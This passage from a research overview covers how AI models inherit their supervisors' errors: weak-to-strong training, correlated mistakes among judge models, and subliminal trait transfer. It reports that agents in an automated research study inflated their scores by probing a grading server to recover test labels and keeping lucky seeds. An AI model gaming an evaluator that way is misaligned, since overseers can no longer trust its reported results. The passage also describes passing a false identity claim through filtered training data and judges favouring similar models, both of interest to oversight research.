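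Without such prior knowledge, the student is much more limited. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a student that has no prior knowledge and sees only its teacher's answers. The student can remove some of the teacher's error. But if the correct answer has a component that the teacher could not represent at all, the student cannot learn that component from the teacher's labels, however much it trains on them. The first premise therefore depends less on the student's size than on whether it learned the relevant facts elsewhere.

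### A guarantee based on disagreement

Under some conditions, a student is guaranteed to do at least as well as its teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves this for regression, in which models predict numbers. Error here is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the truth, and disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Under those conditions, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement after training is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

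The proof treats each possible model as a point, and the disagreement between two models as the squared distance between their points. The student can reach only some of the points, and training moves it to the reachable point nearest the teacher. The proof assumes that the truth is reachable, and that every point on a straight line between two reachable points is too. A small step from the student toward the truth therefore lands on a reachable point, which can't be closer to the teacher than the student already is. This means the directions from the student to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. In the example, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

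The straight-line assumption holds when developers adjust only the last layer of a network, but it can fail when they retrain the whole model. If the student can only approximate the truth, the bound gains an extra term that shrinks as the approximation improves. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, where models choose among categories.

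The guarantee is weakest where inherited falsehoods are most worrying, because the guaranteed gain is only as large as the disagreement that remains between student and teacher, and training minimizes that disagreement. If the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, training reduces the disagreement to zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the student is no worse than the teacher. Any capable language model can represent the false claim that old window glass flows, so the theorem does not rule out the model learning that claim from its supervisor.

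Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a related limit for classification. The student's error can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student that fits its teacher's labels almost perfectly can therefore be only slightly better than the teacher.

Greater capability can therefore enable a successor to find the truth, but it can also make the supervisor's errors easier to copy.

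### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

How easily a student copies its supervisor's errors depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a supervisor labels many statements about old buildings and gets 20% of them wrong. The errors could be random, or the supervisor could mislabel exactly the statements that involve materials flowing.

Suppose also that several labels cover each point, such as five differently worded statements about window glass, and that the student adopts the majority view. The table shows the share of points the student gets wrong.

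| Labels per point | Errors at random | Errors that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 20% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 20% |

Random errors disappear because a majority of 21 labels is almost never wrong when each label is wrong only 20% of the time. But when errors follow the rule, all 21 labels about window glass are wrong together, and adding more only makes the false claim look better supported. Both supervisors are 80% accurate, so accuracy alone cannot show which errors a successor will inherit.

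Burns and colleagues ran almost this comparison. They trained teachers on only some features of a model's internal representation of science questions and students on all of them, so that a student could reproduce its teacher exactly. These students barely improved on their teachers. The researchers then replaced the teachers' labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the teachers' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to one teacher's labels. The student was about as accurate as the original teacher, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

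In a more extreme test, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into each question, so a student could copy it without learning the subject. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

The errors of real models fall between these extremes. In the main experiments, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which means they copied some of the mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy. This finding is the best evidence for the second premise. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

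That evidence may not carry over to today's models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may easily imitate human errors, because their pretraining text is full of human writing. The same concern now applies to errors made by AI models, whose output has become common in training data. A successor trained on a great deal of its supervisor's text may predict the supervisor's mistakes well. Students also tend to gain less from teachers that make the same mistakes as they do.

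Asking a supervisor for more labels doesn't necessarily make its errors random. Wrong guesses about when a church window was made can partly cancel out, but each repetition of the myth that old window glass flows adds the same error.

### Stopping before the errors sink in

A student often learns the task first and its teacher's mistakes later. Burns and colleagues saw this on the preference task when the gap between teacher and student was large. The student's true accuracy rose at first, then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language tasks.

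The researchers could find the best point to stop training only by checking the student against correct answers, which they describe as cheating. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels gave a PGR (performance gap recovered) 10 points lower than stopping at the best point. A developer could use a small set of trusted answers instead, but the best stopping point for those questions may be wrong for others.

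Training a student for too long can cancel the whole gain. Yao and colleagues had GPT-2-Base, a small OpenAI model, teach larger GPT-2 models to recognize the less harmful of two answers. As the students trained for more rounds, their accuracy fell toward the teacher's, and the largest student, GPT-2-XL, ended up below the teacher's 90.95%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a similar pattern in general language modeling, with students trained on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. Students larger than their teachers beat them only when the amount of teacher output was limited. With enough of it, the students' error rose again until it matched the teacher's.

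Oliveira and Paquette's theory shows how this can happen. In their simplified networks, a student learns the broad patterns in its teacher's answers quickly and the fine ones slowly. If the truth lies in the broad patterns, most of the teacher's mistakes are in the fine ones. The student's error comes mainly from what it has yet to learn early in training, and later from the mistakes it has copied. If it trained forever, its error would exactly match the teacher's.

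In the theory, even a well-timed stop cannot bring the student's error below the square of the teacher's, on a scale where 1 is the error of a model that has learned nothing. A teacher with an error of 0.10 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. When the truth combines a broad pattern with a fine one, the student may need to stop early to avoid copying the teacher's mistakes about the broad pattern but train longer to learn the fine one, in which case no single stopping time is ideal. The same problem seems likely in language models, where common and rare facts probably take different amounts of training to learn.

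Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a student that has the same capacity as its teacher and trains until it fits every label. The student can still outperform the teacher if it gets enough labels to learn the task but not so many that it also learns the noise the teacher picked up from its own training data. When the student has more capacity than the teacher, extra labels still do harm in some conditions, but in others they help once the student is large enough.

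Developers can also use regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simpler than its training data would otherwise make it. Moniri and Hassani study ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. With the ordinary penalty, a student can beat its teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too weak and the student makes up for the resulting overfitting. A student whose penalty suits the task better can beat even an optimally tuned teacher. In practice, that advantage might come from a better architecture or better pretraining.

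Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on developers' choices, not just on how strong the models are. If each generation trains on far more of its supervisor's output than the last one did, the correction rate c could fall even as the models improve.

### Letting the student overrule its teacher

Developers can also change the training target to include the student's own judgment. Burns and colleagues did this with a confidence loss, which mixes the teacher's label with the student's current answer. Suppose the teacher gives a true statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student gives it 90%. The method rounds the student's answer up to 100%. With equal weights, the new target is 65%, which favors calling the statement true, whereas the teacher's label alone would have pushed the student toward calling it false. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest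 student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The method also reinforces the student's own mistakes, because the formula doesn't distinguish justified disagreements from confident errors. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the students were smaller, and it failed on some tasks. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to let the student overrule its teacher only when the student was likely to be right. They trained a student with 14 billion parameters to estimate its probability of answering a question correctly. If the estimate was above 80%, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the teacher's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The table shows the PGR on three sets of questions with GPT-2 as the teacher.

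| Training method | Science (SciQ) | Yes/no reading (BoolQ) | Commonsense reading (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels only | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Selective labels | 65% | 15% | 35% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its teacher. With a teacher that was right 79% of the time instead of 65%, the same method recovered 33% of the gap. The student probably has to start out accurate enough for reinforcing its confidence to help.

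The selective method did best on all three tasks, but the student had outside help in learning when to trust itself. Lang and colleagues taught it by comparing its answers with correct ones from other datasets.

### Claude agents take up the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had done much better on weak-to-strong training than its own researchers had. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which the OpenAI students had done worst. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own methods, ran experiments,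 shared results and reached a PGR of 0.97.

A PGR of 0.97 means the student did almost as well as if it had trained on correct labels. But correct answers guided the search for the method. The agents never saw the test labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used those labels to calculate PGR. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

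The methods also transferred unevenly. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics answers but only 0.47 on checking code, still about double what human tuning had achieved there. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the first premise did not hold. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code.

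One method that did well on the chat task, with a PGR of 0.78, uses the student's initial preferences to estimate how reliable each of the teacher's labels is. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it raised the score by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they had not brought out the model's full ability to judge answers, since they only asked it to pick A or B without reasoning first. This single trial of one method doesn't rule out success at that scale, but the 0.97 result isn't evidence of it either.

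#### How one of the methods discounts doubtful labels

Another of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, checks each label against the student's internal activations. It shows the student every pair of answers in both orders. A preference based on quality should reverse when the answers swap places, so a 90% preference for the answer shown first should become 10% after the swap. The method searches the activations for a signal that is both confident and consistent with this reversal. Because the search uses no labels, the signal separates better answers from worse ones without showing which group is which. The method then decides which group is better by choosing the option that agrees with the teacher on most examples.

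Each example then gets a weight. If the signal and the teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidence levels. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a very small number. Suppose the signal is 90% confident, the teacher is 70% confident and the small number is 0.05. The example gets a weight of 0.9 if they agree and 0.035 if they don't. The student trains on examples drawn according to these weights, so this example would be drawn about 26 times as often if they agree. The method then makes small random changes to the student and keeps moving in the directions that make its answers more confident and consistent. Finally, it combines the predictions of 16 students trained this way.

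The weights remove the teacher's errors when the student's activations contradict them, but reinforce errors that the two share. If both favor the answer with the flowing-glass story, the method counts their agreement as evidence that the answer is correct and gives the example a high weight. The consistency test doesn't catch this, because a model that has learned the story as fact will prefer that answer whichever order the answers appear in.

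### Auditing old labels and code

A stronger model can also correct its predecessors by reviewing their work before anyone trains on it again. It is under no pressure to match the labels it reviews, so it doesn't risk overfitting to the supervisor. OpenAI gave an early demonstration in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to critique ChatGPT's answers, mainly its code. Nat McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. Similar critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. The critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone.

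Later in 2024, Omer Nahum and colleagues' *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* applied a similar idea to test data, combining several language models to flag labels in existing datasets that were probably wrong. Correcting those labels substantially raised the models' measured scores, so some right answers had been marked wrong under the old labels. Audits like this can keep wrong labels from lowering a more accurate successor's score.

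The value of an audit depends on its false alarms as well as the errors it finds. Suppose a model audits 100,000 old labels, of which 5% are wrong. It catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct labels, so it flags 4,900 labels, of which 3,000 are wrong. If developers automatically reverse every flagged label, they fix 3,000 errors and create 1,900, so the number of errors falls only from 5,000 to 3,900. If only 1% of the original labels were wrong, the same process would increase the number of errors from 1,000 to 2,380.

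The same recurrence applies here, with c at 60% and n at 2%. The resting point is 3.2%, so automatic correction raises the error rate of any dataset that starts below that. If people instead check the flagged labels and judge them correctly, the false alarms take time to check but add no errors. People also have to check only 4,900 labels instead of 100,000.

The main figure for code is Anthropic's estimate that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That is a useful correction rate, but it leaves about two thirds of the bugs in place. The rate for all bugs could be higher or lower, because the analysis covers only bugs that caused incidents and that people later traced. The estimate also doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so we don't know how many sound changes the reviewer would have questioned.

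Repeating the review would help only if the reviewer missed different bugs each time. If each pass independently caught a third of the remaining bugs, three passes would leave about 30% of the original bugs. But a reviewer that missed the same kinds of bug every time would find almost nothing new after the first pass. A newer model could catch some of those bugs if it didn't have the same weaknesses.

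## Shared blind spots between models

Whether a newer model can catch its predecessor's mistakes depends partly on how much their mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 80% of the time could correct each other if they were wrong about different things, but not if they were wrong about the same things. Most real pairs share some mistakes but not all.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

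Suppose two models check a set of false claims, and each wrongly accepts a share m of them, its miss rate. If the misses are independent, both models accept a given false claim with probability m². Error correlation, r, measures the departure from independence. To calculate it, give each model a 1 for every claim it misses and a 0 for every claim it catches, then take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists. It is 0 for independent misses and 1 if both models miss exactly the same claims. The covariance of the two lists is P(both miss) − m², and the variance of each is m(1 − m), so

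P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

Dividing by m gives the share of the first model's misses that the second model also misses. The second model catches the rest, a share that simplifies to (1 − m)(1 − r). If the second model is a successor reviewing its supervisor's claims, this share is its correction rate, c. The table shows the results for a miss rate of 20%.

| Error correlation (r) | Both models miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches |
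|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.77 | 16% | 18% |

Testing each model alone would give the same accuracy in every row. Better accuracy can't fully make up for correlation. As m approaches zero, the share caught approaches 1 − r, so at r = 0.5 a nearly perfect checker still misses about half the errors that another nearly perfect model missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for miss rates p₁ and p₂:

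P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The probability that two models accept the same false claim, leaving the error unflagged, is called false agreement. If one model misses 10% of false claims and the other misses 5%, this probability is 0.5% when their misses are independent and 5% when the weaker model misses every false claim the better one misses.

### Measures of similarity

Two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim must give the same answer, but on a multiple-choice question they may give different wrong answers. A judge model that would itself choose wrong answer B will mark B as correct but reject wrong answer C, so an error gets past the judge only if both models make the same mistake.

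Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. With three wrong options, random choice would give a rate of one third. The measure does not include how often both models are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of overlap in one number, which they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

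CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled an answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the agreement that independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and k answer options, it is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1). An older measure, error consistency, uses the same formula but counts any two wrong answers as agreement. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals r.

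The measures can rank the same models differently. In the invented example below, every model answers four-option questions with full confidence and is right 80% of the time.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 4% | 16% |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 100% | 33% |
| Error correlation (r) | 0 | 0.75 |
| CAPA | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Both give the same wrong answer, share of all questions | 4% | 5.3% |

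Pair A looks worse by Kim and colleagues' measure, and pair B looks worse by the other two measures. The last row, which determines how many errors get past a judge, is nearly the same for both pairs.

### Similar judges and similar teachers

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade, without an answer key, other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

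This bias can reverse a ranking. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged that Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, was right 71% of the time and that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A developer who chose a successor by this judge's grades would have picked the less accurate model.

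Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model as a judge, with its answers serving as the answer key for other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated models that were more accurate, as successors usually are.

A student model also tends to gain more from a teacher that is less similar to it. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong training of Burns and colleagues with 12 pairs of open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 15 language tasks. The correlation between the pair's similarity before training and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models.

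The students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on labels from teachers that averaged 79.2%. The teachers had already trained on correct answers for each task. The researchers also trained a copy of each student on correct labels to find out where the gains came from. The student was right on 72% of the questions that its teacher got wrong and this copy got right, so it had overcome many of its teacher's errors. It was also right on 42% of the questions that its teacher got right and the copy got wrong, so it had learned things from its teacher that correct labels alone did not bring out.

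Nobody has yet made two models less similar while holding everything else fixed, so these results don't prove that similarity causes the bias or limits the gains.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

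Kim and colleagues found the same trend in two other collections of answers. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, Helm, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. A shared developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points in the first collection and 2 in the second, and a shared base architecture raised it by about 8 in the first. More accurate pairs still agreed more often after the researchers accounted for these factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they will make different mistakes.

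The pattern also appears in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

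The two-checker formula implies that a pair of the small models would both be wrong in about 16% of cases, and a pair of the leading models in about 5%. But each leading model would catch only about 40% of its partner's errors, compared with about 53% for each small model. If the same holds between generations, the correction rate c could fall as models improve. Errors that all the models share are undetectable, so they build up in the recurrence.

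### The forecasting study

The highest correlation in the first table comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For comparison, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in forecasting crowds.

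That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Both forecasters' errors include the same outcome, which by itself makes them correlated. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the outcomes are coin flips. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each error and the forecast contributes 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though the forecasts are unrelated. A correlation of 0.77 between forecasters' errors therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a correlation of 0.77 between checkers' misses.

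People's forecasting errors can also be highly correlated. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) analyzes a survey of professional economists that began in 1968. Averaging many forecasts reduced the squared error only to about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation. If every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation ρ, averaging k forecasts leaves (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k of the squared error, which approaches ρ as k grows. The economists' correlations were therefore roughly 0.8 for growth and 0.6 for inflation, much closer to the models' figure than to the range Spiro cites.

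### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models might make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two models are each wrong on 2% of easy questions and 38% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and their errors are independent within each group. Each model is wrong 20% of the time overall, but both are wrong on 7.2% of questions, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall. Their errors have a correlation of 0.20 even though the models share no misconception.

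*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the strongest case for this explanation. When it adds question difficulty to the statistical baseline that earlier studies used, their results become much weaker and in some cases reverse. The revised baseline treats each answer option separately, so it also accounts for wrong answers that all models are prone to choose.

Researchers can miss a shared misconception if they estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the myth that old window glass flows, this method will treat the question as a hard one with a tempting wrong answer and include the shared error in the baseline. The paper notes that measuring monoculture is "hard precisely when there truly is monoculture".

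Other measures of difficulty explain less. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each example, and Kohli used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges. Sorting the examples into three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, and ten levels explained 13.5%. On two other datasets, ten levels left at least two thirds of the gap unexplained.

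Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the small models' errors instead. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on one dataset (0.465 before, 0.467 after) and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But the small models' errors may poorly predict what is hard for the leading models.

Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem for studies of very accurate models. Suppose 3% of the "correct" choices in a test are wrong, and two judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of the cases. Both judges usually reject the faulty choices, so both are marked wrong on the same cases. Their measured accuracy is about 92%, and their measured error correlation is 0.33, although the true figure is zero. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected their main estimate, but that estimate was for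 the small models, whose many real mistakes outweigh a few bad labels. Faulty answer keys may therefore account for some of the rise in error correlation as models become more capable.

When two checkers miss the same falsehood, it gets through, and the remedy depends on why they missed it. A more accurate model should help if the question was hard, but a shared misconception calls for a checker that learned from different sources.

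### Learning the same error separately or from each other

A shared error is coincident if the models learned it separately, from the same data or through the same methods, and inherited if one model learned it from another's output. Replacing the supervisor can prevent an inherited error, but a successor will probably learn a coincident one under any supervisor.

Models are likely to make the same errors because developers train them on much of the same text. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, compared published descriptions of training data and found that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Some errors may come from people. Spiro found that the topics on which the three models were most biased were largely those on which human forecasters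 had been biased before ChatGPT existed (r = 0.87), but the comparison covers only five topics, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

Two studies also provide direct evidence of inheritance. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) measured how often two models preferred the same answer before and after one trained on another model's output. Agreement rose by as much as 13.2%. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how strongly a judge favored a student trained on text from a model related to the judge. The table gives the average bias.

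| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training text | Bias toward the student |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Training a model on the judge's output created more than twice as much bias as belonging to the same series as the judge. At least for preferences, then, training on another model's output seems to add a good deal to what related models already have in common.

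Inheritance can also spread knowledge. Vu and colleagues studied a setting in which several developers train models on a mixture of their original data and text from one another's models. In both theory and experiments, the models became more alike but also learned things missing from their own data. In the simplified mathematical model, a gap in one developer's data can close over the generations if another developer's data covers it, but this exchange can't correct a misconception common to all the developers' data.

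### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can inherit traits that aren't visible in its training text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the same procedure. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They deleted any output containing anything but numbers, then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it named cats more often than it had before training.

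Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the starting model that teacher and student shared. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting model's by a small change δ. To a first approximation, this changes the teacher's outputs by Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A student that starts from the same model and takes a small training step toward those outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change and δ is η|Jδ|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights, or at least no further from them in the direction of δ, and the student may pick up some of the teacher's other traits. In a student that starts from different weights, the same change δ may not have the same effect.

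Later experiments support a weaker version of this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that a model's internal direction for a trait helps predict that model's own trait-influenced text more reliably than another model's. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models and number sequences, and varied what teacher and student had in common. When both started from the same model, 97% of students came to favor the teacher's animal more than any untreated control student did. Among these, the median rise in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% of students did so, and the median rise was 0.8 points. A shared starting model thus makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities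 for each next word rather than its numbers, a shared starting model gave no consistent advantage.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, always with the same opening instructions in the prompt. The student then mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when given those instructions, compared with 9% before training. It did so in at most 20% of answers when given other instructions or none. The effect vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones (a method called LoRA), although Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full training in a smaller model.

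Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, but one involves a false claim. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers instructed a Qwen teacher to identify itself as GPT. They removed every model name and alias from its output and trained a student, Google's Gemma, on the rest. After training on 100,000 examples, the student ranked GPT first when asked which model it was. The falsehood passed between two companies' models through text that never stated it, so filtering the text for false statements could not have stopped it. It is unknown whether beliefs about the outside world, such as the glass story, can pass this way.

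### What makes a checker more independent

Adding models of the same kind helps very little. Under a standard formula, k judges with average error correlation r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding judges could never raise the equivalent number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

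Judges from different developers are correlated about as strongly as judges from the same developer. In Kohli's study, the average correlation between judges was 0.44 within a developer's family and 0.39 across families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models.

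Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop in correlation that had little practical effect. They gave 15 open-weight models true and false claims from five datasets. With one method of reading the models' judgments, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method it was slightly higher across families than within them. The models' individual error rates contributed about half of this false agreement, and changing families did not reduce those rates.

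The most independent partner for a leading model may be a much weaker one. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading and small open-weight judges. By the general formula, when a leading judge with an 8% error rate is paired with another leading judge, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases. When it is paired with a small judge that is wrong 34% of the time, both are wrong in about 3.6%. But the small judge also disagrees with the leading judge's correct choice in about 30% of cases, compared with 3% for the stronger partner. Using the small judge could be worthwhile if people can settle the disagreements with little effort. It may not be if the judges simply vote, since a mixed panel of 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time and the three leading judges alone 93.3%.

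Training models on different data should do the most to reduce coincident errors, but the evidence is thin. The large developers' datasets overlap, so comparing their models doesn't show what separate data would do. Changing just the random seed is not enough. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their seed, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

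Prompting the same models differently has not made them independent either. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and having the judges reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Goel and colleagues suspect that switching to a different network architecture may also not be enough.

Gorbett and colleagues tried bypassing the models' answers by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell true claims from false ones. With probes and answers set to accept the same share of claims, probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. In the formula, the part due to the two error rates fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation itself was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for probes, so the probes' mistakes were no more independent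 than those in the answers. The probes also had an advantage over the answers because they were trained on correct labels.

The same researchers looked for shared errors without using the correct answers. They showed each model both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, they look the same as two models that are both right.

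Human judges seem more independent than models, at least on Kohli's task. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The estimate is biased in people's favor because Kohli used the human annotators' majority view as the correct answer. If most annotators shared a misconception, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

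Models also learned many of their misconceptions from people. A randomly chosen person may well believe that old window glass flows, and would then do little to correct a model that repeats the claim. Someone who has studied how glassmakers worked would help more, because their answer comes from evidence that the model either wasn't trained on or failed to learn from.

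## What optimization does to errors a judge cannot see

If a judge fails to detect some false claims, training a model to satisfy that judge also rewards those claims. In a common procedure, a model writes many answers, a judge accepts some of them, and the next model trains on the accepted answers. The judge may be the model that wrote the answers or a different one. Either way, filtering removes only the errors the judge detects, and the rest remain in the training data.

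### The generation-verification gap

A model that trains on its own answers can improve only if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this advantage the generation-verification gap and measure it as the accuracy of the model's answers after it filters them minus their accuracy before. If the next model imitates the filtered answers well, its accuracy rises by about the size of the gap.

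Suppose a share p of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share m of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)m)

This is higher than p only if a is larger than m. If a judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy doesn't change, however many answers the model writes.

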